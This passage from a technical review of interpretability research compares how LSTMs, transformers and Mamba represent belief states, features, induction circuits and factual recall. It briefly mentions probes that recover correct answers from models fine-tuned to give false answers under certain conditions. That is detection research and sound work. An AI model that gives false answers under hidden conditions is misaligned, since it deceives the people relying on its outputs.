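One control used untrained networks, which gave poor fits. The other tested how well the map recovered the beliefs of an approximate model that considers only the last three symbols. For the LSTM and the transformer, the $R^2$ for angles fell to between 0.42 and 0.56 on Bloch Walk and to 0.36 on Moon. This rules out a faithful record of the last three symbols, but not every other alternative to the full belief.

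The choice of processes limits the conclusion more than the controls do. In all of them except FRDN, the next-symbol probabilities determine the belief exactly. In Bloch Walk, these probabilities stay between about 18% and 32%. Over that range, the raw scores that a perfect network converts into probabilities deviate from a linear function of the belief by less than 3%, so any network that predicts Bloch Walk well would pass the test.

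FRDN avoids this problem, but it produces so few distinct beliefs that a good fit reveals little about geometry. Whenever it emits an "a", it returns to the same condition, so the belief depends only on the number of b's since the last "a". Sequences of up to eight symbols therefore produce at most 16 different beliefs. If a network with 256 activations represented these 16 cases in independent directions, a linear map could arrange them in any shape. A good fit does show that the network counts the b's since the last "a" and ignores what came before it. The 36 beliefs in the earlier transformer experiment raise the same concern, since the combined layers have many more than 36 dimensions.

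The 2026 study *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* comes closer to testing both requirements at once. It gave a general language model, Qwen3.5-9B, long sequences from several hidden Markov processes as prompts, without training it on them. Linear maps from the model's activations recovered the beliefs on held-out tokens better than they recovered random or shuffled beliefs. For every process except Mess3, the activations also predicted the beliefs better than the true next-symbol probabilities or their logarithms did. A map fitted to one version of a process worked well on similar versions and poorly on dissimilar ones, as one would expect if the geometry depends on the process.

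### Why good prediction requires the belief

Consider a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit, with an observer who doesn't know where in the cycle it started. After "01", the next symbol must be the random bit. After "10", the next symbol is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Both histories give a 50% chance of a 0.

Now suppose a 0 arrives. After "010" the next symbol is certain to be 0, and after "100" it is certain to be 1. A recurrent network that had the same hidden state after "01" and "10" would also have the same state after both longer sequences, so it would make the same prediction for both. It therefore needs different hidden states for "01" and "10", even though the next symbol has the same probabilities after either.

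This argument applies to every pair of histories that imply different futures. Shai and colleagues cite a proof that if a recurrent network predicts the next symbol as well as possible, its hidden state must contain all the past information relevant to the whole future. This requirement comes from the training objective and applies to LSTMs, GRUs and vanilla networks. It is less clear whether it applies to transformers, because a later position can attend to "01" or "10" again. Shai and colleagues hypothesize that it holds for all the layers at a position taken together.

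The objective explains why the information is present, but it doesn't fully explain why a linear map can recover it. In the two-state machine, the chance that the next two symbols are both 1 is $0.592p + 0.052(1-p)$, where $p$ is the belief in A. The probability of any other future is also a linear function of $p$. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) derives the general form:

$$\Pr(\text{future} \mid \text{past}) = \eta^{(\text{past})}\, T^{(\text{future})}\, \mathbf{1}$$

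Here $\eta^{(\text{past})}$ is the belief after the symbols so far, and $T^{(\text{future})}$ is the product of the matrices for the symbols to come. If one belief is halfway between two others, its predictions for every future are also halfway between theirs. Beliefs are therefore natural coordinates for a predictor.

But a network doesn't have to represent beliefs linearly. Rick Goldstein set the weights of a transformer by hand so that it predicted the random-bits process perfectly without a linear representation of the beliefs. A recurrent network could also store the log-odds instead of the probability and convert it when needed. Good performance largely explains why the information is present, but it doesn't require a linear arrangement, so that arrangement is a finding about gradient descent.

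The shared belief geometry is a strong match at the level earlier called representational geometry. Tests that alter the activations could show whether the networks also match in causal variables. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) ran such a test on transformers trained on interacting processes, replacing the belief about one process with a counterfactual one and steering the model accordingly. Neither kind of match shows how a network computes the belief from the symbols, and Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether their transformer has a circuit for Bayesian updating.

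A network can also represent several separate beliefs instead of a single belief vector. For ten independent two-state machines, a joint belief over all combinations of their states would need 1,023 free numbers, but ten separate beliefs would need ten. *Transformers learn factored representations* and *Beliefs in feedback* both report that transformers learn such separate parts. No one in this line of work has tested whether LSTMs, GRUs and vanilla recurrent networks do the same.

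### Attention reaches the belief by a different route

Bayes' rule is recurrent, since each new belief depends on the previous one. An attention layer has to work on all positions in parallel, and the vector it takes from an earlier position can depend only on information at that position. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, asked what the update becomes under this restriction. Their answer starts from the belief with no evidence and adds a separate correction for each symbol:

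$$\Pr(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[\Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \Pr(S_d)\big]$$

Here $S_d$ is the hidden state at position $d$, and $z_s$ is the symbol at position $s$. Each bracket is the change in belief that $z_s$ would justify if the observer had seen no other symbol.

For the two-state machine, the most recent symbol adds 0.24 to the belief in A if it is a 1 and subtracts 0.24 if it is a 0. For earlier symbols, this correction is multiplied by 0.8 for each step back. The table compares the resulting sum with Bayes' rule.

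| Symbols read | Belief in A by Bayes' rule | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| 1, 0 | 0.433 | 0.452 |
| 1, 1 | 0.835 | 0.932 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.862 | 1.086 |

The sum overstates repeated evidence because it ignores what was already known from the earlier symbols, and after three 1s it is no longer a valid probability. A recurrent network can avoid this by applying its squashing function at every step, while a transformer has to correct the total afterwards.

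Piotrowski and colleagues found this division of labour in one-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3. After attention, the activations formed a fractal close to the one the sum predicts and clearly different from the fractal of true beliefs. The match with the prediction was good when the symbols gave medium-strength evidence about the hidden state, and worse when the evidence was stronger or weaker. A small feed-forward network, which works on each position separately, then bent the activations into approximately the fractal of true beliefs. Piotrowski and colleagues didn't fully explain this last step.

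The theory also predicted the attention weights. For a version of Mess3 in which the machine moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$, a symbol's influence should shrink by a factor of $1-3x$ per step. The trained weights decayed at this rate, almost regardless of which symbols appeared.

When $x$ exceeds one third, the factor is negative, so a symbol should count for one hidden state at one step and against it at the next. Attention weights can't be negative, and a transformer with a single attention head learned an incomplete geometry and predicted less well. A transformer with two heads succeeded because one head supplied the positive corrections and the other the negative ones. A recurrent network can represent the same belief without a second component, because a single negative recurrent weight makes a stored value alternate in sign.

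Recurrent and feed-forward networks can also represent the same inputs similarly but differ in how their activity is related across time steps. A vanilla recurrent network unrolled over time is a deep feed-forward network with the same weights in every layer. Bauer, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs*, worked out how this weight sharing changes learning in very wide networks trained with noisy gradient descent. If an input arrives only at the start and training specifies only the final output, the two networks learn the same representations as long as the learning signal is weak. Above a critical signal strength, only the recurrent network's activity becomes aligned from step to step, and one eigenvalue of its weight matrix separates from the rest. Their simulations of a four-pattern classification task showed this change, but the similarities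 between patterns at the last step remained close to those in the feed-forward network.

Sharing also affects outputs that training doesn't specify. When Bauer and colleagues supervised only some steps of a sequence, the theory predicted that the recurrent network would interpolate between those steps, while the feed-forward network would fall back towards the average. The two networks could therefore agree at the trained steps but differ at the others.

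Simplex, the research organisation behind much of the work on belief geometry, expects a similar pattern in general, with the training data largely determining what a network represents on familiar inputs and the architecture also affecting what happens on unfamiliar ones. The comparison of LSTMs, GRUs and vanilla networks doesn't test the claim about unfamiliar inputs, because the researchers analysed the networks on every sequence the training process could produce, up to the training length. Eight symbols also require little memory, so the architectures had few opportunities to diverge.

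### Networks that generate a hidden Markov process

A network that predicts a process has to infer the hidden state from the symbols it reads, whereas one that generates the process can set its own. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained vanilla ReLU networks as generators. At each step, a network received random noise and produced probabilities for three symbols. Training adjusted the weights to make batches of its output sequences resemble a collection of sequences from a hidden Markov model.

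Torre and colleagues found that such a network had a single fixed point, rather than a stable one for each hidden state with noise occasionally moving the network between them. Without noise, the network's state settled at this point from every starting position, but adding noise made it move around a closed orbit, which grew larger as the noise increased. Searching for fixed points without noise, the standard first step in this literature, would have missed most of the mechanism.

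The orbit had slow and fast parts. In the network they examined in most detail, which imitated a machine with two hidden states, the state stayed for a while in one of two slow regions, each favouring a different symbol. It then drifted into a "kick-zone", where the dynamics became unstable in a few directions, and crossed quickly to the other slow region. Noise strongly affected how long the state stayed in each region but barely changed the crossing.

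Torre and colleagues traced the crossings to particular units. Two groups of three "kick neurons" stayed silent in the slow regions and became active at the start of a crossing, one group for each direction. The units in each group excited one another and inhibited the other group. Two larger populations, with about 70 units in total, accumulated the noise and drove the kick neurons towards their threshold. When the researchers silenced the kick neurons, or removed the noise to the population that drove them, the network stayed in its current region. Doubling the kick neurons' activity made the state overshoot the other region. Similar changes to other units left the switching intact.

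The same arrangement recurred when the networks imitated chains of two to five hidden states, a three-state model in which any state could lead to any other, and a ring of four states. For the three-state model and the ring, the networks combined several orbits, each connecting a pair of slow regions. For longer chains, the networks added no slow regions and produced the intermediate probabilities by changing the alignment between the orbit and the readout. The number of hidden states in the data therefore didn't determine the number of slow regions in the network.

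This is evidence that the same mechanism recurs across training processes, but not that it recurs across architectures, because every network was a vanilla ReLU network. The imitation may also be imperfect. In the two-state model, a hidden state lasts 20 steps on average, with a standard deviation of almost 20, because the chance of a switch is 5% at every step however long the state has lasted. Torre and colleagues describe the network's switching as nearly periodic, which suggests more regular durations. Three of their four measures (symbol frequencies, transitions between successive symbols and the share of steps on which the symbol changes) provide little information about the spread of durations. The fourth, a distance between whole sequences, could be sensitive to it.

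The circuit also shows why evidence from predictors doesn't automatically apply to generators. This network receives no symbols from which to infer a hidden state by Bayes' rule. Two networks can therefore need quite different mechanisms even when both have a hidden Markov model as their target.

### What a state-space layer can compute

Mamba and RWKV are recent language-model designs that return to a recurrent state of fixed size. Mamba is a state-space model, which in simplified form updates each entry of its state by

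$$h_t = a(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + b(x_t)$$

The multiplier $a$ resembles an update or forget gate, but it depends only on the layer's input, not on the old state. This makes the update linear in the state, so a computer can process a whole training sequence in parallel. Steps between the layers add the nonlinearity that the update lacks.

Exact belief tracking almost fits this form. An observer can postpone the rescaling in Bayes' rule and multiply by $T^{(x)}$ at each symbol, which is a linear operation. But the matrices of the two-state machine mix the two entries, and no single change of coordinates separates them for both symbols. A single Mamba recurrence keeps its entries separate, so it can't do this update exactly. If the machine never switched states, the matrices would be diagonal and the recurrence could do it. Mamba can therefore directly add up evidence about a fixed hypothesis, but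 it must combine several components or approximate when the hypothesis changes.

Training can evidently find such a combination. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) compared transformers, Mamba, LSTMs and ordinary feed-forward networks on tasks with known Bayesian answers. When Mamba tracked a process with five hidden states, its final layer formed five clusters, one for each state. These clusters correspond to the corners of the space of beliefs, where one state has nearly all the probability. They are weaker evidence of a full belief geometry than the Mess3 fractal, because a network that only classified the current state could also produce them.

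### Features in Mamba and transformers

In natural language nobody knows the correct belief, so researchers compare features instead. They often find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Junxuan Wang and colleagues applied this method to Mamba and a transformer in *Towards Universality* (2024), and reported that most features in one model had a similar feature in the other.

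Two studies from 2026 appear to reach opposite conclusions. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj (2026) compared Mamba-130m with the transformer Pythia-70m on 10 million tokens. He scored pairs of features by their Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both are active divided by the number on which at least one is. He reported that 99.98% of Mamba's features cluster near the upper limit of alignment, and found no evidence of systematic divergence.

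*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) gives these figures for Mamba and transformer circuits:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Similarity of activations | 0.78 |
| Overall architectural equivalence | 0.57 |
| Functional similarity | 0.23 |
| Features transferable between architectures | 5% |

It concludes that features which look alike often encode different information.

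The numbers are compatible because they measure different things. Two features can be active on exactly the same tokens, giving a Jaccard similarity of 1, and still have different effects. The same gap between activity and function appeared in the LSTM whose most count-like units did not transfer the count.

Jaccard similarity also depends on how often features are active. Two unrelated features score about 0.005 if each is active on 1% of tokens, but about 0.82 if each is active on 90%. Choosing the best match from thousands of candidates raises the score further. An overlap score therefore needs to be compared with the score expected by chance and with the score between two transformers that differ only in their random starting weights. Even transformers from different families can distribute the same information differently, so a mismatch between Mamba and one transformer isn't necessarily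 caused by recurrence.

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* also compared Mamba's circuits across types of text. The circuits were consistent across linguistic tasks, but long-range control flow and dependencies between particular tokens seemed to require specialised ones. Architectures may likewise be more alike in how they process the general meaning of a text than in how they handle tasks that depend on an exact earlier token, because attention and a compressed state retrieve that token in different ways.

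### Induction, factual recall and steering

In one such task, induction, a model that has seen "Harry Potter" in a text should predict "Potter" when "Harry" appears again. In a transformer, one attention head marks each position with the identity of the token before it. Another then finds a position whose mark matches the current token and copies the token there. Wang and colleagues found a circuit with a similar structure in Mamba, except that Mamba wrote information about a token into its recurrent state at the following position. They called this shift, which the transformer did not show, the "off-by-one" motif. So the two models perform the operations in the same order but with different parts.

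When Simplex trained transformers and recurrent networks on data from several distinct sources, both showed abrupt drops in loss like those that accompany the formation of induction heads. The recurrent networks have no attention heads, so they must identify the source in some other way. Simplex calls the evidence preliminary, and similar loss curves do not show that the networks learned the same circuit.

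Some studies compare how different architectures recall facts, such as the city where a landmark stands. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) blocked information from passing between tokens in two generations of Mamba. Some patterns of information flow appeared in all the models it examined, including transformers, while others varied with the architecture. In 2024, Arnab Sen Sharma, David Atkinson and David Bau had used interchange interventions on Mamba. They found that the middle layers had strong effects at the last token of the subject's name and that later layers had their largest effects at the end of the prompt, as in transformers. An editing method developed for transformers could also insert new facts into Mamba. These interventions are more direct evidence than feature overlap would be that facts enter the computation at similar places in Mamba and transformers.

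In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), Gonçalo Paulo, Thomas Marshall and Nora Belrose tried three methods on Mamba and RWKV: steering a model by adding a vector to its activations, reading its likely output from intermediate layers, and using probes to recover correct answers from models fine-tuned to give false ones under certain conditions. Most of the methods worked. This shows that the relevant information is accessible in similar ways as in transformers, but a probe or a steering vector can succeed on two models that compute the information differently.

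They also found that the compressed state could make some of the methods more effective. A recurrent model stores the past in a state vector, so an intervention on that vector can influence all later tokens. A transformer has no single vector like this, because its record of the past grows by one entry per layer with every token.
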